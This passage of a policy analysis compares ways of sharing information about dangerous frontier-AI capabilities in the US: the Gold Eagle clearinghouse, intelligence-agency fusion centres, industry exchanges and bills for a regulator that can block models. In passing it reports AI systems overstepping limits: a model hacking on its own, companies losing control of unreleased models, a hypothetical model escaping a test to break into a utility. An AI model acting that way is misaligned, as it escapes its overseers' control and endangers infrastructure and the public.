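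Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, objects that being labelled a covered frontier model isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly says that a company can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true of the label, because the NSA's director decides which models get it. But the order attaches no duty to the label, so the developer can still refuse to hand over the model. Koopman's worry would be more serious if Congress or another agency later attached rules to the label.

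The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which are private or university bodies that work mainly for the government, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that this would take extra time and money but considers that manageable, because the centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and Defense Department contracts.

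Those contracts are also a weakness of the idea. They make the centres independent of AI developers, but less so of the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs. One centre the proposal names, the Software Engineering Institute, is already handling reports for Gold Eagle. Such an outside assessor could catch technical errors in the tests, but it might be slower to object if the NSA set the threshold in the wrong place.

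The same proposal calls for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Four Comcast employees had made a similar argument in a paper for Aspen Digital in May, before the order, when developers alone decided who got early access. They warned that no single company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure runs on, so private choices would leave some industries exposed. They also thought that an organisation left out could not tell whether it was excluded because of its risk level or its lack of connections. Public rules would cover who can apply, what they must do with the access, and in what order they get it. Comcast runs communications networks and would be an obvious applicant, but the argument applies at least as well to a small water utility with no lobbyist. The order gave the government part of the decision over who gets access, but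 did not make that decision any more public.

### The case for a voluntary system

Supporters of the voluntary approach first point to its speed. Gold Eagle opened 42 days after Trump signed the order, while Congress has enacted nothing from the plan that Kraprayoon and colleagues published in 2024. Attackers are moving quickly too. Cybersecurity Dive cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had worked out how to exploit a flaw. A clearinghouse that shortened this delay would do some good even if it never collected any findings about AI models.

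The second part of the case is that the government needs cooperation. It doesn't own most of the software or infrastructure at risk, so it needs the people who do to write and install the patches. Gold Eagle also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share cyber threat data. Having a university centre handle reports may help as well. K&L Gates notes that federally funded research centres must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private firms, so a software maker has less reason to fear that its secrets will reach a rival. However, the centre must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the defence department, which some companies may find less reassuring.

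The arrangement also places no legal restriction on releases. The order's opening section promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and section 3(c) puts that promise into effect. IAPS, the think tank behind the longer 2024 proposal, reacted favourably, although it had wanted compulsory reports. Its executive director, Jenny Marron, said the order strengthened the partnership between government and industry. IAPS also saw the order as the beginning of institutions that could be useful as AI improves, even though it concentrates on cybersecurity. This reaction suggests that IAPS regards the order as a first step.

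### What the critics doubt

The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, warning that a voluntary system could have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. A law requiring developers to take part could close the first gap, but it wouldn't help with a dangerous model that the NSA's definition missed. The service leaves Congress to decide whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release.

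Gold Eagle can stop its participants from scanning the same program twice, but researchers elsewhere will keep reporting flaws directly to software makers, Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive. She thought coordinating the government's own scanning was a more realistic goal. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, agreed that few people who find flaws would go to the clearinghouse first, though they might turn to it when a flaw needed a national response.

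The two disagree about how much help is needed with checking reports. Lorenc said organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense, so the concern was a bit outdated. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, argues that people still do most of the checking and fixing. Both could be right, since Lorenc was describing organisations with experience of Mythos and similar models. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program may not have the models or the time.

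Fixing flaws is the bigger bottleneck, as Anthropic's earlier reports showed, and maintainers would still have to make the repairs even with a better-sorted list. According to a White House official cited by The Record, a team of engineers from industry and government would "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. Gold Eagle could reduce maintainers' workload if those engineers write patches, but if they mostly rank flaws, it will only help maintainers decide what to fix first.

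Critics also dislike the choice of the Treasury. Moussouris said that researchers and software makers had built up decades of trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but had nothing comparable with the Treasury. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the choice reflects the importance of protecting banks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's earlier role in talks with AI developers. But it questions why the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise have only consulting roles. CISA replied in part in its August fact sheet, saying it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

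Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, went further and told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had no need to step in because the private sector was doing a great job. He would rather it restored CISA's staff and partnerships. Corridor sells AI security tools, and Lorenc's company runs Athena, a private programme that does some of the same work as Gold Eagle, so neither man is disinterested. Still, Stamos's alternative has some merit. Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about software flaws, and the agency had relationships with infrastructure operators before the administration froze many of those relationships.

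Finally, Moussouris echoed the Congressional Research Service's warning about hackers, because VINCE would hold many unpatched flaws in one place. Officials said at the launch that they were building a way to share details of the flaws without leaks. Holding those details for as short a time as possible would also limit the damage, but that again depends on how quickly someone can fix each flaw.

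### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. The week before, AI executives had visited the White House and signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would in effect police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is to coordinate the federal effort on AI, aiming to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It is also to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

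Clayton's colleagues in the group are Michael; Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the new project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). This is odd because the group is supposed to work with infrastructure operators, and CISA is the civilian agency with the most experience of doing so. None of the four officials comes from the Treasury either, although it leads Gold Eagle.

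The relationship between the two bodies is unclear. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, while the task force deals with AI policy as a whole and has begun collecting incident reports. A single event could easily concern both. If a model escaped from a test and broke into a utility, Gold Eagle would want to know what flaw let it in, and the task force would want to know how it escaped. The utility would need both answers and might have to get them from two places.

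The task force also shifts the balance of power between agencies. The order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and let the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a separate national security memorandum that told the director of national intelligence, among others, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, now also leads the White House's work on AI.

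## The proposal for a centre led by the intelligence agencies

The 2024 proposal treats AI companies as the main source of scarce information, since they can test models nobody else has seen. Some researchers think the government's information can be just as scarce. A developer may discover that its model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but it probably doesn't know whether anybody is trying to, or which step they keep failing at. An intelligence agency might know both but not know that a new model can get people past that step. Each needs the other's information to judge how urgent the danger is.

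How much the government can add to what companies already know depends on the threat. Companies see many cyberattacks themselves, and a US official told The Cipher Brief that industry had "equal intelligence in most cases" about activity on its own networks. Attempts to make biological or nuclear weapons are rare, and much of the information about them is classified, so the argument for a centre led by the intelligence agencies is stronger for those threats.

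### The 2026 playbook

IAPS now partly shares this view. A 2024 memo by its researchers proposed putting the coordinating office in the Commerce Department. *After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino that IAPS published in May 2026, recommends that the White House make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Clayton now heads, the federal "fusion point" for AI risk information.

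The main reason given for choosing ODNI is that it is the natural place to collect classified intelligence about threats. The Commerce Department's testing centre would continue to hear from companies and outside testers, because it is considered better placed to do so. ODNI would replace Commerce as the coordinator, combining the two streams and sending the results to CISA and other defenders.

The playbook also gives ODNI work that a Commerce office would struggle to do. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind America's. They want ODNI to track foreign computing power, models and talent, and to develop warning signs that AI is nearing a dangerous level of ability, tied to responses such as tighter export controls. In the power-grid example, the main question was whether a rival would catch up before the utilities finished their repairs. If the rival is in China,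 estimating how soon it will catch up is a job for intelligence agencies.

Rosen and Covino leave much of the design open. They ask for at least $84 million a year for the testing centre, about ten times the cost of the 2024 "fire alarm", but give no figure for the ODNI hub and don't call for a law requiring companies to report to it. The White House could set up the hub without Congress, so a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump rescinded the 2023 order.

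### Hersman's fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman (2026) sets out a fuller design in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. She wrote in July, two weeks after Anthropic restored access to the two models that the government had made it suspend. She thought both sides had been playing a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went along.

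Hersman proposes a standing AI Threat Fusion Center that frontier developers and the government would govern together. It would combine the NSA's technical specialists with the CIA's analysts, and exchange staff with the Defense Department. She doesn't choose an institution to house it, but she says it needs the secure networks, buildings and legal authorities of the intelligence agencies. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center.

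Companies would tell the centre about suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and outputs, what their models can do, and signs that foreign actors were targeting them. They would withhold trade secrets and any logs that identified users. In return they would get intelligence about who is seeking dangerous capabilities and how, which would help them design filters and decide how strong their safeguards need to be. The centre would also test models on classified computers. Capability reports would therefore be only part of its work, whereas they were the main business of the 2024 office.

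Hersman would start with biology, where she sees the biggest gap in sharing. She also thinks biological findings are harder to interpret than cyber ones, because biological attacks are so rare that there is little to compare a worrying test result with. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and the route from a model's ability to an attack is fairly clear. She cites a 2025 study in which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but concedes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Intelligence about real attempts could help close that gap. Biological results are also harder to share, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself help an attacker, and sending it to the wrong person may break export-control law.

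### Giving intelligence to developers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, wants the government to share more intelligence with developers but doesn't put an intelligence agency in charge. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, and that the government has intelligence and long experience that could help companies protect them. Where sharing intelligence would reveal a source or a method of spying, CSET suggests that agencies can at least teach companies how the agencies secure their own sites.

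Government testers can also use classified information to test a company's models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, already checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET wants the Commerce centre and the national laboratories to continue similar work on chemical and biological risks, using classified data. A company can then learn that its model is dangerous without seeing the classified data. This avoids many problems with security clearances, but a developer may have trouble fixing a model if it learns only that the model failed.

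CSET suggests that the Commerce testing centre or BIS receive sensitive findings and pass them on, which is close to what the 2024 memo called for. Someone could accept the whole case for giving intelligence to developers and still want Commerce to run the office.

### How classified sharing would work

An intelligence agency might learn that a group abroad is asking AI models for help growing a virus and keeps failing at one step. The agency couldn't simply email its report to every developer, because the report might expose an informant.

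The centre could show the report to a few company employees who hold security clearances. Hersman expects their number to stay small, because clearances are slow to obtain and would go only to US citizens. An expert without one might get a "one-time read-on", meaning permission to see a particular secret. But cleared employees who learn what the group in the report is asking for can't tell an uncleared colleague who builds the model's filters.

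The agency would write a second version for that colleague. Intelligence reports sometimes have a "tear line", below which the agency leaves out anything that would show how it got the information. Below the line, it might write only that people trying to grow certain viruses are asking for help with a particular step, which may be enough to improve a filter. Hersman also proposes lowering the classification of secrets after a set time.

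Full discussions would need secure rooms, and tests would need classified computers. NIAC (2023), a council that advises the president on infrastructure, had already recommended in 2019 that government intelligence analysts work alongside cleared experts from companies. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, wanted ODNI to lead joint operations with infrastructure operators because it thought sharing information was not enough.

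By 2024, ODNI had started some of the work that such a centre would need. It was training staff to downgrade classified information for companies, according to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024). Federal News Network reports that ODNI was also preparing guidance on one-time read-ins and a library of products cleared for outsiders.

### What the agencies already share

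Some sharing with AI companies has begun. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave ODNI, the NSA and two departments 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI models, and help with vetting staff. Hersman saw the memorandum as an opening for her centre, but complained that it focused on cyber and relied on ad hoc arrangements.

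On 8 December, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign spies who were targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The Washington Post reported the same day that the CIA had set up a unit to brief leading AI companies on China's AI work (The Express Tribune, *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms*, 2026). The briefings are meant to help American firms keep their lead. According to the Post, they appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving companies foreign trade secrets (Political Wire, *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies*, 2026).

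So agencies can get secrets to AI companies when they want to. But these efforts are meant to protect the companies and help them compete. They may preserve some lead time by making theft harder, but they don't give hospitals information about what to fix.

### Getting a warning to a hospital

Most small hospitals and utilities probably employ nobody with a security clearance. To address this, the playbook proposes that ODNI build separate channels at suitable classification levels, modelled on its Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative (CI3). Through CI3, infrastructure staff with Secret-level clearances can attend a monthly briefing by secure video at state and local centres around the country.

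That reaches well beyond Washington, but waiting up to a month for the next briefing could use up half of the two months the utilities had in the power-grid example. The briefings are also designed to add classified background to cybersecurity alerts that are already public, so another body, usually CISA, still has to issue the alert.

Tear-line summaries are a better answer, because a hospital needs to know what to repair and by when, but not which group is planning the attack. An official must still agree to release each summary, and an agency worried about its informant has good reason to hesitate.

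An intelligence hub could also delay warnings. A company's test result normally starts out unclassified, and the company could warn a utility about it over the phone. Once analysts combine the result with an informant's report, the combined document is secret, so the original finding would need a separate route to defenders. Hersman's plan is safer because her centre would fill gaps in classified sharing and leave other channels alone, whereas under the playbook, AI risk information in general would pass through ODNI. CSET warns that too much secrecy would also keep civil society from responding and could cause mistrust abroad.

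### When an agency wants to use the capability

Intelligence agencies sometimes benefit from the weaknesses that defenders want to fix. If a model found a way to break a widely used cipher, for example, the NSA might prefer to keep the method secret for a while so it could read foreign messages.

The cryptography discoveries of December 2026 show how hard this would be to judge from outside. The government did warn the public. But the press also reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, and the agency didn't say whether it had (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA told Axios that it was not slowing down advances in technology. If it did make the request, it may have wanted to prevent the theft of dangerous results, to keep a weakness for its own use, or both.

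In reply, Hersman proposes isolating the centre from foreign intelligence collection. That would help, but it would be harder inside ODNI, whose director oversees the agencies that collect foreign intelligence.

### Information about Americans

US intelligence agencies face legal limits on what they may do with information about Americans, and many users of American AI models are Americans. A file of suspicious prompts about viruses could easily include those of a graduate student doing homework. Hersman would deal with this by keeping identifiable logs out of the centre, giving it no role in domestic law enforcement, and writing its oversight rules into law. This works well enough for spotting trends, but if someone were close to making a weapon, the government would need a name and would have to get it by another legal route.

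Privacy groups may not be reassured. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. In August 2025, ODNI accused one of its own centres of working with social media companies in ways that may have turned intelligence against Americans. Whatever the merits of that charge, it gives AI companies reason to wonder how a later administration would describe their cooperation.

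Hersman also wants a firewall to stop regulators and prosecutors from using what companies share to punish them. Clayton's two jobs make that awkward because he would be on both sides of the firewall. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force Clayton chairs is looking for ways to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

### Companies with foreign customers

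A German bank might hesitate to buy AI services from a company that passes prompts to a centre staffed partly by the CIA. The reported briefings on China could add to such doubts, because foreign competitors can now suggest that American firms profit from espionage.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies want closer ties with the intelligence agencies. CSET notes that they have asked Trump to "streamline industry engagement" with national security agencies. They have also been hiring from US intelligence to protect themselves against foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Outside AI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce once urged Congress to fund an ODNI programme that would treat infrastructure companies as customers for intelligence.

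All of this shows that companies like receiving help, but it is weaker evidence that they would share information about their own users. If the rules were public, a developer could cite Hersman's ban on identifiable logs to reassure the German bank. Secret membership would make it harder to reassure anyone, and the Post could not establish which companies were getting the CIA's briefings.

### Whether ODNI could do the work

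ODNI has shed much of the capacity that the playbook relies on. In August 2025 it called its cyber-threat and biosecurity centres redundant and began moving their core functions elsewhere in the office. One reason it gave was that the National Intelligence Council, its main analytical body, already monitored those threats. Officials told Defense One (2025) that the cyber centre was critical for sharing information across the government.

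The council was then also cut, by about 20 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). By July 2026, ODNI as a whole had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 staff it had when Trump returned to office.

Clayton has been asking some of those who left to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). But when ODNI downgraded its biosecurity centre, it also said that acting on global health issues fell well outside its core mission. If the White House put Hersman's centre in ODNI, that position would have to change before work could start on the threat she puts first.

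## The proposal to let industry or an independent body run the exchange

An AI company may hesitate to tell a government about a dangerous capability if that government can restrict its models, as the US government did with Anthropic's in June 2026. It might speak more freely to other companies, or to a neutral body that can't punish anyone. Some people therefore want industry or an independent organisation to run the exchange.

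The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large AI companies, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing depends on trust, which companies lose if they expect a disclosure to bring a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. If telling other companies about a problem also created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would "rationally limit what they share". The Forum accepts that governments need formal reports of serious incidents, but it wants near misses and early warning signs to go through separate, voluntary channels. That would suit its members, who would have less to report, but what happened to Anthropic makes the Forum's concern hard to dismiss.

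### How a sharing centre works

The usual model is an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Companies in industries such as banking began forming these centres in the late 1990s, with encouragement from the White House. Most are private non-profits that each serve one industry.

Suppose a utility notices someone trying to get into its control system through a flaw in a common program. It sends the details to the electricity industry's centre and asks to stay anonymous. The centre's analysts check whether other members have seen the same thing, then send an alert that describes the attack without naming the utility. Members value the anonymity because a company that admits to a break-in may alarm its customers.

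A new member usually has to show that it belongs to the industry and agree to keep information confidential. Centres commonly label their alerts using the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours tell recipients how far they may pass something on:

- red: only the people who received it;
- amber: people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients;
- green: the wider community, but not the public;
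- clear: anyone.

The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own, so a centre enforces them mainly by threatening to expel members. The 2024 proposal mentioned them as one option for handling information about AI capabilities, alongside stricter government protections.

Members' dues fund many of the centres, which is awkward when the organisations that most need warnings have the least money. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments. According to a letter from Senate Democrats, the Department of Homeland Security designated it in 2010 as their main source of cyber threat intelligence. It relied heavily on federal money until the government withdrew its funding in 2025, then began charging members. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated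 security employees. The non-profit that runs the centre is now testing whether OpenAI's technology can help these governments find flaws and decide which to fix first.

### The AI centre the government promised

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the national cyber director's office to set up an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators.

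In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft plan for the centre was still under government review, with no timetable. He wanted to get the centre right so that companies wouldn't later feel they needed "a separate, parallel group". The government does not appear to have opened the centre by December 2026. Gold Eagle now takes in reports of software flaws, but that leaves out much of what an AI-ISAC was meant to handle. In November the White House task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

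Meanwhile, more parallel groups have formed. A private Florida organisation called AI-ISAC launched in October 2025, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the centre the government promised, but a finder could easily confuse the two. Telecoms companies have also formed their own centre, according to The Cyber Express's *US Telecom Giants Launch Private ISAC to Counter AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

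An alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed the most ambitious of the new plans, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026. The alliance formed six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Hugging Face helped Nvidia, Cisco and others draft the plan. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify anyone affected, look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way, and publish advice. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which no single vendor could control the findings.

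Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports. When an AI agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, there is no breach to make the news or flaw to patch, so other companies running similar agents never find out. Reporting a near miss can also reveal a capability before it does harm. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Without them, SAFE might receive a report from the organisation attacked by a model but not from the company that could explain the model's behaviour.

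### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Those three companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks;
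- threats to the models, including who might be trying to steal or manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Capabilities of concern are close to what the 2024 proposal wanted companies to report, but under the agreement the reports go to other developers. In the power-grid example, five rival companies might learn of the danger and test their own models for it. Under the Forum's published list of permitted uses, they may use the reports to improve their safeguards, tests and security. The list doesn't mention warning a power company, which wouldn't learn of the danger unless someone contacted it separately.

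The Frontier Model Forum says members have used the agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used shared material to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published the number of reports or described a case in which one member warned the others about a dangerous capability.

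The best-known use of industry information-sharing involves the copying of AI models. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. The copying is done by training one model on another's answers, which can transfer the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is a safety problem, but stopping it also protects the companies' business, so competitors would be expected to cooperate on it.

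Other frontier developers, such as xAI, are outside the agreement. So are independent researchers, government agencies and the operators of hospitals and power grids. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring what it could share with governments. It hasn't published the full agreement, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that withholds a finding.

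Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than building new institutions. He also argued that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos should not have surprised anyone (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later, and Mythos scored 93%. AISI's measure of hacking ability showed a much bigger jump, so the surprise was more understandable than Meserole suggests. But if he is right that the trend was plain, the existing channels have a weakness, because Forum members had been free for a year to tell one another about dangerous capabilities and officials were still caught off guard.

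### An independent coordinator

Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred a government office because national security is the government's job and its agencies have expertise, for example on biological weapons, that is hard to find elsewhere. If the government didn't create one, their fallback was an independent coordinator at an organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, both of which have experience running federally funded research centres. The coordinator would receive reports from companies and researchers and pass them to industry and government. Setting it up would not require a law or an executive order, and it might hire faster than an agency short of money or limited to staff with security clearances. But it might need legal protection from antitrust suits if it passed information between competitors.

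The Software Engineering Institute already handles software flaws for Gold Eagle, so it could add capability reports without building relationships from scratch, though it would need more analysts.

A coordinator's independence also depends on who funds it. MITRE runs the main public catalogue of software flaws under a federal contract that nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended it. AI companies could fund a coordinator instead, but it would then rely on money from the companies whose findings it had to judge.

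An appendix to the longer 2024 paper compares the proposed government office with an ISAC for AI, which a bipartisan group of senators had just suggested Congress consider. It raises two objections to the ISAC. The first is that ISACs are usually private, while reports of dangerous capabilities may affect national security and need strong protection. That is a fair concern, although the developers already hold the most sensitive material, including the models. The second is that a general centre for "AI risks" would receive so many reports that an urgent one could go unread. This is a good reason to limit what the centre collects, but it has little to do with who runs it, since the Forum is private and has a narrow remit, and a government office could easily have a broad one.

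### What a private exchange can and can't do

Expertise is the best reason to let industry run the exchange. An engineer at a rival company can understand a worrying test result and check the same day whether her company's model can do the same thing, while a government analyst may first have to ask for access to the model.

The argument that an exchange outside government would be faster is weaker. Members can share information quickly once an exchange exists, but creating one takes time. In July 2023, the Forum received its mandate to set up information sharing. Its members signed the agreement 20 months later, after lawyers had helped define its scope and protections. The government set up Gold Eagle much faster, though it left many details unsettled.

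Companies may be more candid with a private body because it is further from enforcement, but they would still be sharing information with competitors. If a company warns that its unreleased model can break into power grids, rivals also learn what is possible and perhaps what the company will launch next. Even with restrictions on how rivals use the information, their engineers would still know it. Anonymity helps less than it does in an ISAC with thousands of members, because six companies can often guess which of them sent a report. Jailbreaks are easier to share, since the same trick may work on everyone's models. The examples the Forum has published fit this pattern, although it may have kept more sensitive ones private.

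A private exchange also can't order defenders, such as hospitals and utilities, to act. A federal coordinator couldn't order most of them to act either, but it could call on agencies that have money, staff and, in some industries, regulatory powers.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to create a stronger private body, the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

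The AI companies modelled their proposed body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA's power comes largely from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies wanted federal oversight for their body too, until that plan stalled within the administration. They have not said how the body would enforce its standards. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside it at first, according to 李's Chinese summary of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry fear that the body would let the leading companies write rules that shut out competitors.

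### Letting industry collect and government distribute

A mixed design would try to keep the candour of a private exchange while getting warnings to defenders. In the power-grid example, the developer would report its finding to an industry body, whose other members would test their own models. The body would then send the government a short report on what the models could do and how many developers had such models, without company names or training methods. A federal coordinator would add any intelligence about attackers, and CISA would warn utilities through the electricity industry's ISAC.

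The AI-ISAC that Cybersecurity Dive described in February would have worked much like this. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a related pilot for AI developers, based on government programmes such as the Energy Department's CRISP. In CRISP, by contrast, utilities supply data from their networks, a government laboratory compares it with classified intelligence, and the industry's ISAC helps share the results.

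The hard part is deciding which findings the industry body must hand over. If members can veto a report, the government will learn only what they want it to know. If every report goes to the government automatically, companies may treat the industry body as an arm of the government and tell it less. They could agree on a threshold in advance. For example, the body might have to pass on a finding that a model could attack infrastructure without expert help, but could keep a new jailbreak among its members. That would require a clearer definition of a dangerous capability than anyone has yet agreed on.

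Having two offices sort each report would also reduce the defenders' lead time. The government would still need its own way to receive reports, because independent researchers and developers outside the industry body would have nowhere else to send them.

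## The proposal for a regulator that can also block models

A developer could report a model as dangerous and then sell it, and none of the offices described so far could itself stop the sale. Gold Eagle can't order repairs, and an industry exchange can do little more than expel a member. In the power-grid example, the developer could report the model on Monday and start selling it on Tuesday, before the utilities had time to act on the warning.

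A regulator with the power to block the model could give them that time. If the utilities needed four months to repair their software, the government could delay the release by that long. The order wouldn't stop a foreign rival or a thief with a copy of the model, and it wouldn't make utilities install the patches. But it would prevent attackers from buying the capability, which is the easiest way to get it.

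Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued in a September letter to the Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

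The idea of a regulator that can block models predates this year's incidents. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing power. The idea has gained support since an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A regulator would need good information to know when to use a kill switch, as much as any other office would.

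### The three bills

Congress was considering three broader proposals by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that all three share the same basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later (press release, Targeted News Service). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still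 a discussion draft, which Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released on 2 December (Targeted News Service).

| Bill | Who would check models | What would govern release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
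| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government would have to approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The 2026 order expressly creates no licence, but the government has still stepped in over models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

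The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because the Commerce Department's testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the inputs used to build them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban AI research done entirely by AI. Such limits would go well beyond what an information office needs, although slower progress would give defenders more time between one dangerous capability and the next.

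### What the regulator would learn

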